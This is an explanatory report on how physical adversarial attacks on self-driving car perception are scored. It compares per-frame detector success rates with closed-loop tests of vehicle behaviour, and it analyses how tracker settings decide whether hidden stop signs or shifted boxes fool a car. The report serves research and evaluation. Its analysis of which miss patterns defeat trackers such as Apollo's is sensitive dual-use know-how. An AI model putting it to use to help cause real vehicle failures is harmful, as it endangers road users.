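# System-level and component-level metrics for attacks on autonomous driving perception

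## Driving stacks, perception attacks and the two levels of evaluation

A self-driving car's driving stack is the chain of programs that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking. It begins with perception, which finds and labels the objects around the car. Most perception software today consists of deep neural networks, and a carefully designed change to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make their output wrong. Researchers call an image or object with such a change an adversarial example.

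Since 2017, security researchers have tested adversarial examples on the perception software of self-driving cars, very often by putting printed patterns on stop signs. They can score an attack by counting the video frames in which the software misses the sign or by checking whether the car stops. The two scores can disagree badly, so the choice between them affects which attacks look dangerous and which defenses look worth building.

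### From camera to brake

A self-driving car's camera produces a stream of still images, and an object detector processes them one at a time. For each image, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. YOLO, a family of fast detectors common in this research, processes each image in a single pass. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes version 2, which divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell. Each box gets a probability that it contains any object, plus a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, then removes redundant boxes that overlap. The detector misses a stop sign when no box labeled "stop sign" clears the threshold in that image. Faster R-CNN, also common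 in this research, first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one, which is usually slower and more accurate.

One image matters little by itself. At 30 mph, the car takes about 3.4 seconds to cover the last 45 meters before the sign, so a camera taking 20 images a second would give the detector about 67 chances to find the sign.

The tracking module joins these separate detections into a running record of each object, called a track, which can continue even if the detector misses the object in a few images. Prediction estimates where other moving road users, such as the truck on the cross street, will go next. Planning computes a trajectory that slows the car and ends at the stop line, and control converts that trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. A localization module also estimates the car's own position, often by matching sensor data to a detailed map.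 As the car slows, the next image comes from a slightly different place, and the cycle repeats. Each decision thus changes what the sensors pick up next, and engineers call this feedback closed-loop control.

Many cars add other sensors. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and radar does so with radio waves, and fusion software combines their data with the camera's. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 48 papers on perception attacks, point out that each module in the chain relies on the output of the one before it being correct, so a perception error can cascade into a bad plan and a dangerous maneuver. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security.)

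Much of the experimental work uses three software projects. Baidu's Apollo is a full, open-source driving stack of industrial quality. Autoware is another open-source stack, which the Autoware Foundation describes as modular and covering everything from perception to control. openpilot, from comma.ai, is a more modest system that upgrades the driver assistance in more than 300 supported cars and requires the human driver to keep watching the road.

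Describing a driving stack as a sequence of modules is a simplification, and it is becoming less accurate. In an end-to-end design, a single network maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, wrote that industry-grade systems were predominantly modular, because modular stacks are easier to debug and to write safety rules into, and that end-to-end designs were used only for demonstrations. That account is now out of date, since AMD's *Advancing Open Autonomous Driving Perception at Scale* describes work to prepare an end-to-end Autoware model for production cars. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, also list openpilot as end-to-end. However, most of the security research still assumes a modular stack.

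### Patches, posters and false signals

An attacker at the roadside can change the scene the camera records, but cannot edit pixels inside the car's computer. The usual tools are a patch, which is a sticker that covers part of an object, and a poster that covers a whole sign. Other attackers reshape an object or interfere with a sensor directly, for example by firing laser pulses that add false points to a LiDAR scan. Of the attacks Shen and colleagues surveyed, 63% altered the physical surroundings and 28% interfered with a sensor. Stop signs are a popular target partly because they are flat and anyone can print one, as Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) note in *ShapeShifter*.

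The attacks have two main aims. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses these names. Eykholt and colleagues earlier called them "disappearance" and "creation" attacks. A car that misses a stop sign may drive through the junction, and one that detects a false obstacle may brake hard in traffic or stop for a long time and block the road.

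Some attacks fit neither description neatly. Chen and colleagues designed one of their stop signs so that the detector would label it "person". This counts as a success in a frame-by-frame score because the detector no longer reports a stop sign. But a car might well slow down for a detected person too, and nobody can tell whether it would from the detector's output alone.

### Scoring the detector and scoring the car

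Shen and colleagues give the definitions that most of the later literature follows. Component-level evaluation measures an attack's effect on the targeted module, without the rest of the stack or closed-loop control. For the stop sign, researchers film the altered sign, run the detector on the video and report the share of frames in which it fails, called the attack success rate (ASR). System-level evaluation measures how the vehicle drives with the full stack running in a closed loop, either in a real car or in a simulator. For the same sign, researchers count the runs in which the car crosses the stop line. Only about a quarter of the works in the survey included a system-level test.

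Papers use different terms for the two levels. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues write "model-level", which means the same as component-level. But *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against end-to-end driving systems, also applies "system level" to tests that run the whole system on recorded drives. In such a test the car's decisions don't affect the next image, so it would not count as system-level under Shen and colleagues' definition.

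Two problems, which Shen and colleagues call semantic gaps, underlie the two levels of evaluation. The first gap is between the physical world and the model's input. An attacker may know exactly which pixel values would defeat a detector but be unable to produce them, because printers have a limited range of colors and the pattern has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light. Much of the technical effort in attack papers goes into this problem.

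The second gap is between the model's error and the vehicle's behavior. An attack can succeed against the module without changing how the vehicle drives, because the object the detector misses may still be too far away to matter, or the tracker may carry it through the missed frames. The rest of this report is about this gap. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still gives it as a central reason for testing attacks on physical hardware with the loop closed.

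Later modules can either filter out an attack's effects or make them worse. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, draws each attack as a path from false signal to physical consequence and attaches a condition to every step. In one example, a LiDAR attack makes a nonexistent car appear ahead. To cause hard braking directly, the false car has to appear very close, and placing false objects within 5 meters is difficult against modern sensors. A false car that moves at medium range is easier to produce. The tracker follows it, the prediction module extrapolates its track into the real car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision. These paths are expert judgments about how stacks behave, not measurements. If they are right, a component-level score can understate an attack as well as overstate it.

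### The three parts of a system model

To predict what the car will do, a researcher has to specify much more than the detector. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) calls the full specification a system model and divides it into three parts.

- **The driving system.** This is the rest of the stack around the attacked module, with closed-loop control. For an attack on the detector it means tracking, planning and control.
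- **The vehicle.** Control engineers call the physical machine under control the "plant". Its model includes the limits on acceleration and braking, how fast the steering can turn, and where the sensors sit. For a stop sign the important quantities are the shortest distance in which the car can stop and the distance at which the stop line drops out of the camera's view, which depends on the length of the hood and the position of the camera.
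- **The operating scenario.** This covers the speed limit, the width of the lane, where the sign stands and which way it faces, and how cars normally approach it. It also includes the attacker's goal, stated as something the vehicle does, such as crossing the stop line.

Changing any of the three can change whether the same attack is judged successful. For example, a patch might hide a stop sign beyond 20 meters but fail at closer range. A car that needs 15 meters to stop can still stop in time, but a loaded truck that needs 25 meters cannot, even though the detector's frame-by-frame results are identical in both vehicles.

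Experimenters can easily get the scenario wrong without noticing. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier experimenters moved the camera straight toward the sign and imitated other viewing angles by rotating the sign. Real stop signs stand at the side of the road and cars drive past them, so Wang and colleagues filmed along the direction of travel, from 45 meters away down to 4.

### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

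Researchers have disagreed about how much a misdetection matters since the first papers on the subject. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that earlier physical demonstrations had photographed printed images from short range, whereas a car's camera keeps moving. They printed altered stop signs, photographed them at two distances and counted how many had lost their effect. For one of the three attack methods they tried against YOLO, the share rose from 32% at 0.5 meters to 86% at 1.5 meters. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it with YOLO running. In one case, YOLO labeled the sign a sports ball for two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They concluded that an altered sign would fool the detector only from a narrow range of distances, and that a simple majority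 vote over recent frames would still let the car detect the sign. They conceded that their attack on the detector was not ideal.

Evtimov and colleagues had already produced physical stop signs that fooled a classifier, a program that labels a picture already cropped to the sign. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's images and videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. A detector has to locate the sign before labeling it, and because the boxes it draws are never quite accurate, the pattern reaches the labeling step shifted and rescaled. Lu, Sibai and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector.

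About two months later, in December, three of the same four researchers reported successful attacks in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Two of their three printed designs fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, with a much more extreme pattern, went undetected in a drive-by video, though they said poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped. The same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reported that a printed sign and a set of stickers worked against YOLO.

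Fuller demonstrations came in 2018. Chen and colleagues put their three printed signs next to a real stop sign in a parking lot and filmed them with a phone while driving toward them at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It recognized the "person" sign as a stop sign in one of 405 frames and never recognized the other two. Eykholt and colleagues fooled YOLO outdoors in 72.5% of frames with a poster and in 63.5% with stickers.

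Shen and colleagues count the "no need to worry" claim among the early beliefs that later work overturned. They are right in the narrow sense that some patterns do survive a change of distance. The majority vote would not have protected a car against Chen and colleagues' signs either. But both 2018 teams only ran a detector on video, without a driving stack or a car that had to stop. Eykholt and colleagues left open the question of moving vehicles, and Chen and colleagues wrote that their kind of attack had yet to be shown to work on safety-critical systems. Even under the sticker attack, YOLO still detected the sign in more than a third of the frames, and nobody had yet checked whether that would be enough for a car to stop.

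## Per-frame success rates and the case against them

Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers outdoors on 230 frames of video. YOLO found no stop sign in 146 of those frames, so they reported a success rate of 63.5%. Most component-level scores for hiding attacks start from a count like this, but researchers differ over which frames to count, how to average them and what to compare the result with. Those choices can change a score by tens of percentage points.

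### Counting frames

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), write the formula out:

success rate = (frames in which the attack fools the detector ÷ all frames in the video) × 100

Whether a frame counts as a success depends partly on the detector's confidence threshold. Eykholt and colleagues kept YOLO's boxes if they scored above 0.1, although the default was 0.25, and their version of Faster R-CNN had a default of 0.8. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5 when they tried their stickers on other detectors. A higher threshold discards more boxes, which raises a hiding attack's success rate on the same video, and few readers will check the threshold before comparing two papers' percentages.

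Distance matters more, and a single percentage for the whole video doesn't show its effect. Zhao and colleagues split the approach to the sign into 5-meter ranges and filmed each from four angles. On average, their stickers hid the sign from the detector in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 meters but in only 70% at 10 to 15 meters, because the detector works better when the sign is larger in the image. Their appearing attack, a poster that YOLO detects as a stop sign, instead worked best up close.

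There are also two ways to compute that percentage. Zhao and colleagues pool all the frames. A camera taking η frames a second in a car moving at v meters a second records η/v frames per meter, so if the car slows down near the sign, the close-up frames get more weight. Wang and colleagues compute a rate for each distance range and take the unweighted mean, so every range counts equally, even though the nearest is 1 meter long and the others are 5 meters.

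Either average can fail to show where an attack works. In a simulation, Wang and colleagues tested a version of Eykholt's patch that they had optimized for a wide range of sign sizes. Its success rate averaged 51.9% over seven distance ranges between 4 and 35 meters. The patch hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 meters and in almost all frames beyond 25 meters, but in no more than 6.1% of frames in any range between 5 and 20 meters.

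An average also discards the order of the misses. If a detector misses the sign in 50 frames out of 100, the ASR is 50% whether it misses every other frame or 50 in a row. With a 20-frame-per-second camera, the car is never without a detection for more than an instant in the first case, but gets none for two and a half seconds in the second.

Zhao and colleagues added a second measure that takes some account of this. They computed the success rate for every stretch of 100 consecutive frames filmed from more than 10 meters away and reported the highest value. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames last 3.3 seconds, and they wanted to see whether enough failures occurred in that time to cause a wrong decision. The new measure gave much higher success rates. Outdoors, three of their four sticker styles hid the sign from YOLOv3 in over half of all frames, and in about 93% or more of the frames in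 the stretch where each worked best.

This "best 100 frames" score makes the attack look more effective than it was, because it is a maximum chosen after the fact. It does not show where on the road those frames were filmed. It also depends on the camera's speed, which was very low. The videos covered the distance from 25 meters to about 1 meter in 604 to 1,894 frames, so at a steady pace 100 frames cover between 1 and 4 meters of road. A car at 30 km/h covers 4 meters in half a second. In 3.3 seconds, it would cover 28 meters, more than the entire approach.

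Zhao and colleagues also mounted a phone in a real car and drove past the sign at about 30 km/h. The stickers hid the sign from the detector in 72% of frames on a straight road and in 60% during a left turn at a crossroads, only slightly less than at 6 km/h. Because a person was driving, the test could not show whether a self-driving car would have stopped.

### Average precision

Papers on LiDAR often report a drop in average precision instead of an ASR. Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds in a single number, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of that number over object classes, such as cars and pedestrians.

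The usual test of whether a detection is correct compares the detector's box with the object's true box, dividing the region they share by the total region they cover. In *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on LiDAR, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) accept a detection if this ratio exceeds one threshold and the confidence score exceeds another.

*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) divides the mean average precision (mAP) on attacked data by the mAP on clean data, so a ratio of 100% means that the attack had no effect on mAP. The team ran a detector called SECOND on 3,000 LiDAR scans from five minutes of simulated city driving, before and after altering the scans. Moving the LiDAR points by up to 10 centimeters reduced the ratio to 73.2%. Deleting the 1% of points that mattered most to the detector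 reduced it only to 91.8%.

The ratio has an advantage over an ASR because dividing by the clean score builds in a benign baseline. But mAP averages over every object in every scan, and some objects matter far more to planning than others. In one scan that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues show, deleting 1% of the points made the detector miss an object completely. An 8% drop in the average describes the danger poorly if that object is a car directly ahead, though the loss may not matter at all if the car is parked across the street.

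### What an ordinary stop sign scores

A plain ASR has no such baseline, so it counts every frame in which the detector misses the altered sign, including those in which it would have missed an ordinary sign too. Detectors miss ordinary signs, particularly distant ones. Lu and colleagues noticed in 2017 that both YOLO and Faster R-CNN became less accurate as the sign shrank in the image, and that YOLO failed much sooner.

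Wang and colleagues reproduced Eykholt's sticker attack, RP2, and first tested it as Eykholt had, within 30 feet (9 meters) of the sign. It hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 61.0% of frames, close to the original 63.5%. The rate rose to 71.2% over their own roadside approach, which starts 45 meters away. This increase seems odd because the second test is harder and more realistic.

The explanation is in the detection rates for each distance, which Wang and colleagues also measured for an ordinary sign. Subtracting those rates from 100% gives the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed each sign:

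| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign missed | RP2 sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% |
| Plain mean of the nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

The nine rates for the RP2 sign average 71.2%, which is the published figure. The nine rates for the ordinary stop sign average 66.4%, so by this metric a sign with nothing on it counts as a successful attack about two-thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues do not report the second average (their results table has a dash in its place), so it is recalculated here from their data.

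In five of the nine ranges, YOLOv2 never detected the ordinary sign, so the stickers could not have reduced detection there. Between 10 and 20 meters, it detected the RP2 sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. Those differences are only 3 to 5 percentage points, and each rate comes from at least 400 frames, so they may well be due to chance. The stickers had a clear effect only within the last 10 meters.

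Other ways of averaging make the attack look even weaker. Weighting each range by its length, which is equivalent to counting frames from a car at constant speed, gives 74.1% for the RP2 sign and 72.9% for the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues also report a score for the "system-critical range", the distances at which hiding the sign can still change whether the car stops in time. RP2 scores 33.1%, the mean of the three ranges from 5 to 20 meters. Applying the same formula to the ordinary sign gives 32.5%.

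RP2 is the worst case because YOLOv2 had the shortest detection range of the four detectors that Wang and colleagues tested. The same calculation gives an ordinary sign a score of 44.5% against YOLOv3, 26.0% against YOLOv5 and zero against Faster R-CNN, which detected it in every frame out to 45 meters. The two attacks on YOLOv3 scored 53.1% and 53.3%, the one on YOLOv5 scored 41.0% and the one on Faster R-CNN scored 5.2%. RP2 therefore has the highest published score but exceeds its baseline by only about 5 points, while the YOLOv5 attack exceeds its baseline by about 15. The published ranking of the attacks largely reflects how poorly the detectors perform at a distance.

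The main result of Wang and colleagues is that an attack with a success rate above 70% never made the simulated car run the stop sign. This doesn't show that the rest of the driving stack can compensate for a severe attack, because the attack barely changed the detector's output at the distances that mattered. The rest of the stack did compensate for some missed detections, though. At 25 mph, the car also stopped for the ordinary sign in every run, even though the detector missed that sign in most of the distance ranges.

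A high success rate sometimes does reflect the attack rather than the detector's baseline miss rate. Zhao and colleagues also filmed an ordinary sign and reported its detection rates in an appendix. At 20 to 25 meters, averaged over their four angles, YOLOv3 missed the ordinary sign in about 15% of frames and the sign with stickers in 89%, so the attack caused most of the misses. The baseline depends on the detector, the camera and the viewing angle, so researchers have to measure it again in every experiment, which takes one more video.

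### From a missed frame to a missed goal

A benign baseline would fix the arithmetic. The security researchers who criticize per-frame scores have a further objection, which would stand even if every paper reported a baseline. Wang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both make it, and it has a simple structure:

1. Researchers justify these attacks by the crashes or traffic violations that they could cause.
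2. An error in one component need not cause a crash or a violation.
3. Therefore, a component-level score by itself does not show that an attack achieves its goal.

The claim about motives is easy to confirm. Zhao and colleagues say that researchers often target stop signs because the signs are connected to traffic safety. They conclude from their drive at 30 km/h that the attack could cause serious problems for self-driving cars. Shen and colleagues found that 96.3% of the attacks they surveyed aim to corrupt the output of an AI component, and they discuss collisions, traffic violations and stuck cars as the harms of such attacks.

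The case against per-frame success rates does not always apply. Zhao and colleagues also mention surveillance cameras. If a surveillance system exists to report dangerous people or objects, an attack that keeps one out of the report has already caused harm, and the per-frame success rate is close to the right measure. The case also does not apply to researchers who only want to know how neural networks fail, unless they make claims about road safety.

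The claim about component errors predates this dispute and comes from the verification of cyber-physical systems, machines whose software controls a physical process. Engineers in that field start with a requirement for the whole machine, such as that a car must never hit the vehicle in front, and search for conditions under which the machine violates it. A detector's mistake matters to them only if it leads to a violation. For example, an emergency-braking system that misses a distant car may still detect it in time to brake.

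Wang and colleagues credit two works from this field: a 2019 paper by Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues on VerifAI, a toolkit for designing and analyzing systems that contain AI, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry. Shen and colleagues took the word "semantic" in their terminology from "semantic adversarial deep learning", an earlier idea of Seshia and colleagues. Wang and colleagues say they were not the first to study how component errors affect a whole system, and they cite computer-vision papers on the subject going back to 1991. Their claim to novelty is measuring the gap for adversarial attacks on autonomous systems.

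Safety engineers have reached a similar position with little attention to attackers. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite two safety standards for autonomous systems, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, that emphasize the connection between a model's errors and failures of the system around it. They also cite Salay and colleagues, who found that the link between a vehicle's safety requirements and the performance guarantees for its perception software is missing.

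One example is enough to show that an error *need not* cause harm, and Wang and colleagues provide five attacks that fooled detectors to varying degrees but caused no stop-sign violations. Their data also suggest that the per-frame score is a bad guide to which attacks are dangerous. A redesigned RP2 patch scored only 3 points higher overall, at 74.2%, but made the car run the sign in nine out of ten runs at 25 mph.

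An attack that researchers have tested only on a detector might still be dangerous, but they haven't shown that it is, even if its score is high. The component score is still useful, though. If the detector never misses the sign, a hiding attack aimed at that detector can't affect the car, so a score near zero (after subtracting the baseline) is evidence that the attack won't work on the full system.

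Per-frame rates can also be useful as one input among several. Zhang and colleagues agree that success against a component does not guarantee harm to the system, but they include per-frame rates when they map how sensor attacks spread through a vehicle. In their scheme, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can get at most a "medium" rating for continuity. They also rate how precisely the attacker controls the error, how severe it is and how close to the car it occurs. Even Wang and colleagues needed per-frame rates for their driving tests, where the rate measured at each distance determined how often the simulated car failed to see the sign.

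The best defense of component-level testing is practical. Shen and colleagues say that a test vehicle costs about $250,000, requires a test site and exposes people to danger. Simulators are far cheaper, but researchers have to modify them to simulate an attack. A detector test needs a printer, a phone and a graphics card. Its results are also easier to compare between laboratories, whereas the outcome of a driving test depends on the speed, the road and the rest of the stack. Shen and colleagues agree that system-level results are comparable only when the scenario is the same and the metric is calculated the same way. These are good reasons to start with the detector, but a detector score is still not evidence about crashes.

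### How many studies test the car

Shen and colleagues counted how often researchers had gone beyond component-level metrics. They searched the leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics from 2017 to 2021 and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere, for a total of 53 papers. The count covers 63 entries because some papers attack several components or propose both an attack and a defense.

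Of these 63 entries, 16 (25.4%) included a system-level evaluation, and the other 74.6% tested only the component. In total, 90.5% included a component-level evaluation, which implies that ten entries did both and six tested only the whole system. Camera object detection was the most heavily studied component, but only 7.4% of its entries included a system-level evaluation, so the effect of these attacks on a car was among the least understood.

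The sample probably makes the field look better than it was. Shen and colleagues left out papers that alter pixels digitally without explaining how an attacker could do so on the road, and papers on general image classifiers that driving systems don't use. Researchers who write such papers have little reason to test a car, so including those papers would likely have lowered the share further.

Shen and colleagues compare their numbers with those from earlier surveys of two neighboring fields. System-level evaluations appeared in 100% of the attack papers in drone security and 94% of those on speech recognition and speaker identification. They conclude that research on self-driving cars lags behind. That seems right, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. A drone is much cheaper than a self-driving car and can crash in an empty field. A speech recognizer's transcript is already close to the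 final product, so testing the whole system may require little more than testing the model. Neither difference does much to excuse skipping simulation, which was available to everyone. Among the papers with system-level tests, Shen and colleagues list eight that used simulation and three that used a real vehicle.

A later review produced a far more dramatic pair of numbers. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched three databases for papers from January 2017 to January 2024, found 9,748 and finished with 21 that met their criteria. It would be tempting to conclude that only 0.2% of the research tests what the vehicle does. Their procedure shows why that would be wrong:

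- **The search was very broad.** It looked for words meaning "autonomous", "vehicle" and "attack" in titles, abstracts and keywords. The synonyms included boats, tractors and spacecraft, and nothing in the query required a paper to involve deep learning. Many of the results were never candidates.
- **A filter on journals and conferences removed 88% of the results before anyone judged a paper by its title.** It kept the most frequent venues, dropped those without security-related words in their names and restored a list of prominent ones. That left 1,125 papers, and any system-level studies published elsewhere were lost.
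- **Three reviewers' judgments of relevance did most of the rest.** Titles reduced the 1,125 to 83 and abstracts reduced those to 30. Following citations in both directions brought the number back up to 50.
- **The final reading removed papers for several different reasons.** Some attacked a sensor's hardware without involving a deep-learning model. Others ran the attack only on a dataset, or reported no failure of the vehicle.

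Even the last step, which cut 50 papers to 21, gives no usable percentage, because the reviewers had already chosen those 50 because they seemed relevant. The reviewers say their rule against dataset-only tests, which also ruled out tests on footage from manually driven cars, excluded many papers. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding, but it is not an independent count.

The review is more useful as a description of the studies that do test the vehicle. Its taxonomy sorts them into 12 categories and records the model's error separately from what the vehicle did as a result. The recorded outcomes include crashes, leaving the lane or the road, sudden changes of speed and ignored signs or traffic lights. Eighteen of the 21 papers concern cars and three concern drones. Most used a simulator, and only one reported a crash involving a pedestrian.

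Newer surveys divide the literature differently. Khan and colleagues, whose survey covers papers from 2019 to 2025, record whether each attack was tested in simulation, on a dataset or in the real world, and they list limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps. Shen and colleagues asked a different question. The outdoor sticker test by Eykholt and colleagues took place in the real world, but it involved no self-driving car and so couldn't show how one would respond. A simulated drive with the full stack running can show that, even though the sign isn't real.

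Shen and colleagues' figures are thus the most direct count, but they stop in 2021. Later papers include both system-level and component-level evaluations. *AD²* calls open-loop tests insufficient and compares driving under attack with normal driving in a closed loop, which also provides the benign baseline. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues linked a driving simulator to traffic and radio-network simulators and made the result compatible with outside driving software, but they evaluated their attacks by running a single detector on recorded scans.

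## Object tracking and the number of frames an attack must win

A per-frame average discards the order of missed detections. That order matters because the tracking module keeps a sign in its records through short gaps between detections but may drop it after a long one. A hiding attack on an existing track therefore needs an unbroken run of misses, and two tracker settings determine how long that run must be.

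### Tracking by detection

Apollo, Autoware and many other stacks use a method called tracking by detection, in which the tracker works from the boxes that the detector outputs. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual design. The tracker repeats the following steps for every frame:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now, from the object's last estimated position and velocity.
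2. It compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes, usually by how much they overlap, and finds the best overall set of pairs with a method called the Hungarian algorithm. Boxes that overlap too little stay unmatched.
3. It corrects the position and velocity of each matched track, using the new detection.
4. It treats an unmatched detection as a candidate for a new track. The candidate becomes a track only after H consecutive frames with a detection. H, the hit count, keeps brief false detections out of the records.
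5. It lets an unmatched track continue on prediction alone, and deletes the track after R consecutive frames without a match. R is called the reserved age.

The predictions and corrections come from a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements. Suppose a track puts an object at pixel 100, moving 2 pixels per frame. The filter predicts pixel 102 for the next frame. If the detector then finds the object at pixel 106, the corrected position is 102 + K × (106 − 102). K is between 0 and 1 and equals P ÷ (P + N), where P is the filter's uncertainty about its prediction and N is the noise the engineers expect in the detections. If K is 0.5, the new position is 104. The filter also raises its velocity estimate, because the object was farther along than predicted. If the detector finds nothing, the filter makes no correction and the track keeps moving at 2 pixels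 per frame.

Jia and colleagues follow earlier tracking research in recommending that H be 0.2 times the frame rate and R be 2 times the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, H is 6 and R is 60, so a new object enters the records after a fifth of a second and stays there for two seconds after its last detection.

The open-source driving stacks use much shorter settings. Wang and colleagues list H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware.AI, an early version of Autoware. They also list a research tracker with H = 4 and R = 40, which matches the two-second rule for a camera that takes 20 frames per second. With that camera, a car at 25 mph covers 22 meters before the research tracker deletes a track, but only about 3.4 meters with Apollo's setting. (Some commercial cars remember traffic signs for far longer than either.)

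### From a miss rate to a lost track

Suppose an attack makes the detector miss an object with probability p, independently in each frame. The probability that the detector misses the object in all of R given consecutive frames is p^R. For R = 60, this is about 0.30 if the attack works in 98% of frames, but 0.002 if it works in 90%. For R = 6, it is 0.12 even if the attack works in just 70% of frames.

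The real chance of losing the track is higher because the run of misses can start at many points during the approach. For an approach of N frames, where N is between R and 2R, the chance of at least one run of R misses is:

p^R × [1 + (N − R)(1 − p)]

The 1 in the brackets stands for a run that starts at the first frame. Each of the other N − R starting points adds the chance of a detection followed by R misses. A longer approach has room for several separate runs, which takes a slightly longer calculation. The results for 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, are:

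| Frames missed | R | Chance that R given frames are all misses | Chance of such a run somewhere in 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60 | 30% | 54% |
| 90% | 60 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 60 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 70% | 6 | 12% | 99% |
| 50% | 6 | 1.6% | 55% |

Whether an attack deletes a track depends heavily on the tracker's setting. An attack that succeeds on 70% of frames has practically no chance of deleting a track under the two-second rule, but with Apollo's setting it would almost certainly delete the track at some point in the approach.

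However, the tracker can restore a deleted track after four detections in a row (H = 4). If the detector still finds the object in half of the frames, this takes 30 frames on average, or one second. At 30% of frames, it takes 175 frames on average, which is longer than the whole approach.

Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, and that no existing attack came close. The 98% figure is 59/60, because if the detector finds the object even once in 60 frames, the count of misses restarts and the tracker keeps the track.

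This illustrates well how tracking filters out errors, but it is a poor general threshold. The same arithmetic gives 5/6, or 83%, for Apollo's R of 6, and Zhao and colleagues' stickers had already exceeded that rate in their best 100-frame stretches. Jia and colleagues note that real stacks tend to use smaller values of R and H. An attack with a much lower average can also succeed if its misses are consecutive.

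The 98% figure also assumes that the tracker already has a track for the object. Stickers on a stop sign are there from the beginning, so the attacker may not have to delete a track. The attacker only has to prevent H consecutive detections until the car is too close to stop. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames and H is 6, the chance that six given frames are all detections is one in a million. The hit count protects the car from false objects, but here it makes a real sign easier to hide.

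This did not help the original stop-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, because the detectors found the signs too often at close range. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 meters to stop. At 15 to 20 meters from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames under one of the attacks. In their tests, the car was always tracking the sign before it reached its minimum braking distance. In separate tests, they also varied the tracker's settings and the braking together.

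### Why misses come in runs

Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so an attack's results in them are not fully independent. If glare, distance or the viewing angle helps a sticker hide a sign in one frame, the same condition will usually be present in the next.

The chance of a long run of misses depends heavily on whether misses in successive frames are correlated. If the detector misses the sign in 70% of frames overall, but the chance of another miss immediately after a miss is 98%, the chance of missing it in 60 consecutive frames is 0.70 × 0.98^59, or about 21%. If frames were independent, that chance would be about one in two billion, although the attack's reported success rate would still be 70%.

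The longest run of misses is therefore more informative than the average. Researchers can also report the share of approaches in which a run is long enough to delete the track, for several values of R. They can calculate either number from their existing videos, without a driving stack. They should give the run's length in seconds at a realistic driving speed, since slow filming inflates it.

The closed-loop simulation by Wang and colleagues only partly deals with this problem. It uses a separate miss rate for each distance range, which preserves the long blocks of misses far from the sign. But within each range, the team dropped detections at random and independently. Long runs of misses and long runs of detections would both be rarer in the simulation than on a real road with the same average miss rate, so the error could favor either the attacker or the car. The error matters little where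 the miss rate is close to 0% or 100%, and more in between.

### Moving a track instead of deleting it

Tracking can also make a brief attack more powerful. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that replaces the detector's box around an object with a similar one shifted slightly to one side. The shifted box still overlaps the box the tracker predicted, so the tracker accepts the match and the Kalman filter gives the track a false sideways velocity. After a few frames, the track has moved so far from the real object that the two no longer match.

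After the attack stops, the false track can survive for R frames, and the tracker needs H detections to create a new track for the real object. With the recommended settings, a parked car could seem to pull into the road for two seconds, which might cause an emergency stop, or the car ahead could seem to leave the lane and then go untracked for a fifth of a second.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 video clips from Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of recorded drives. They counted an attack as successful if the object's detected box no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended. Success took two to three attacked frames on average, and nearly every attempt succeeded with three. A single frame was enough in 50% or 30% of attempts, depending on the noise level assumed in the Kalman filter.

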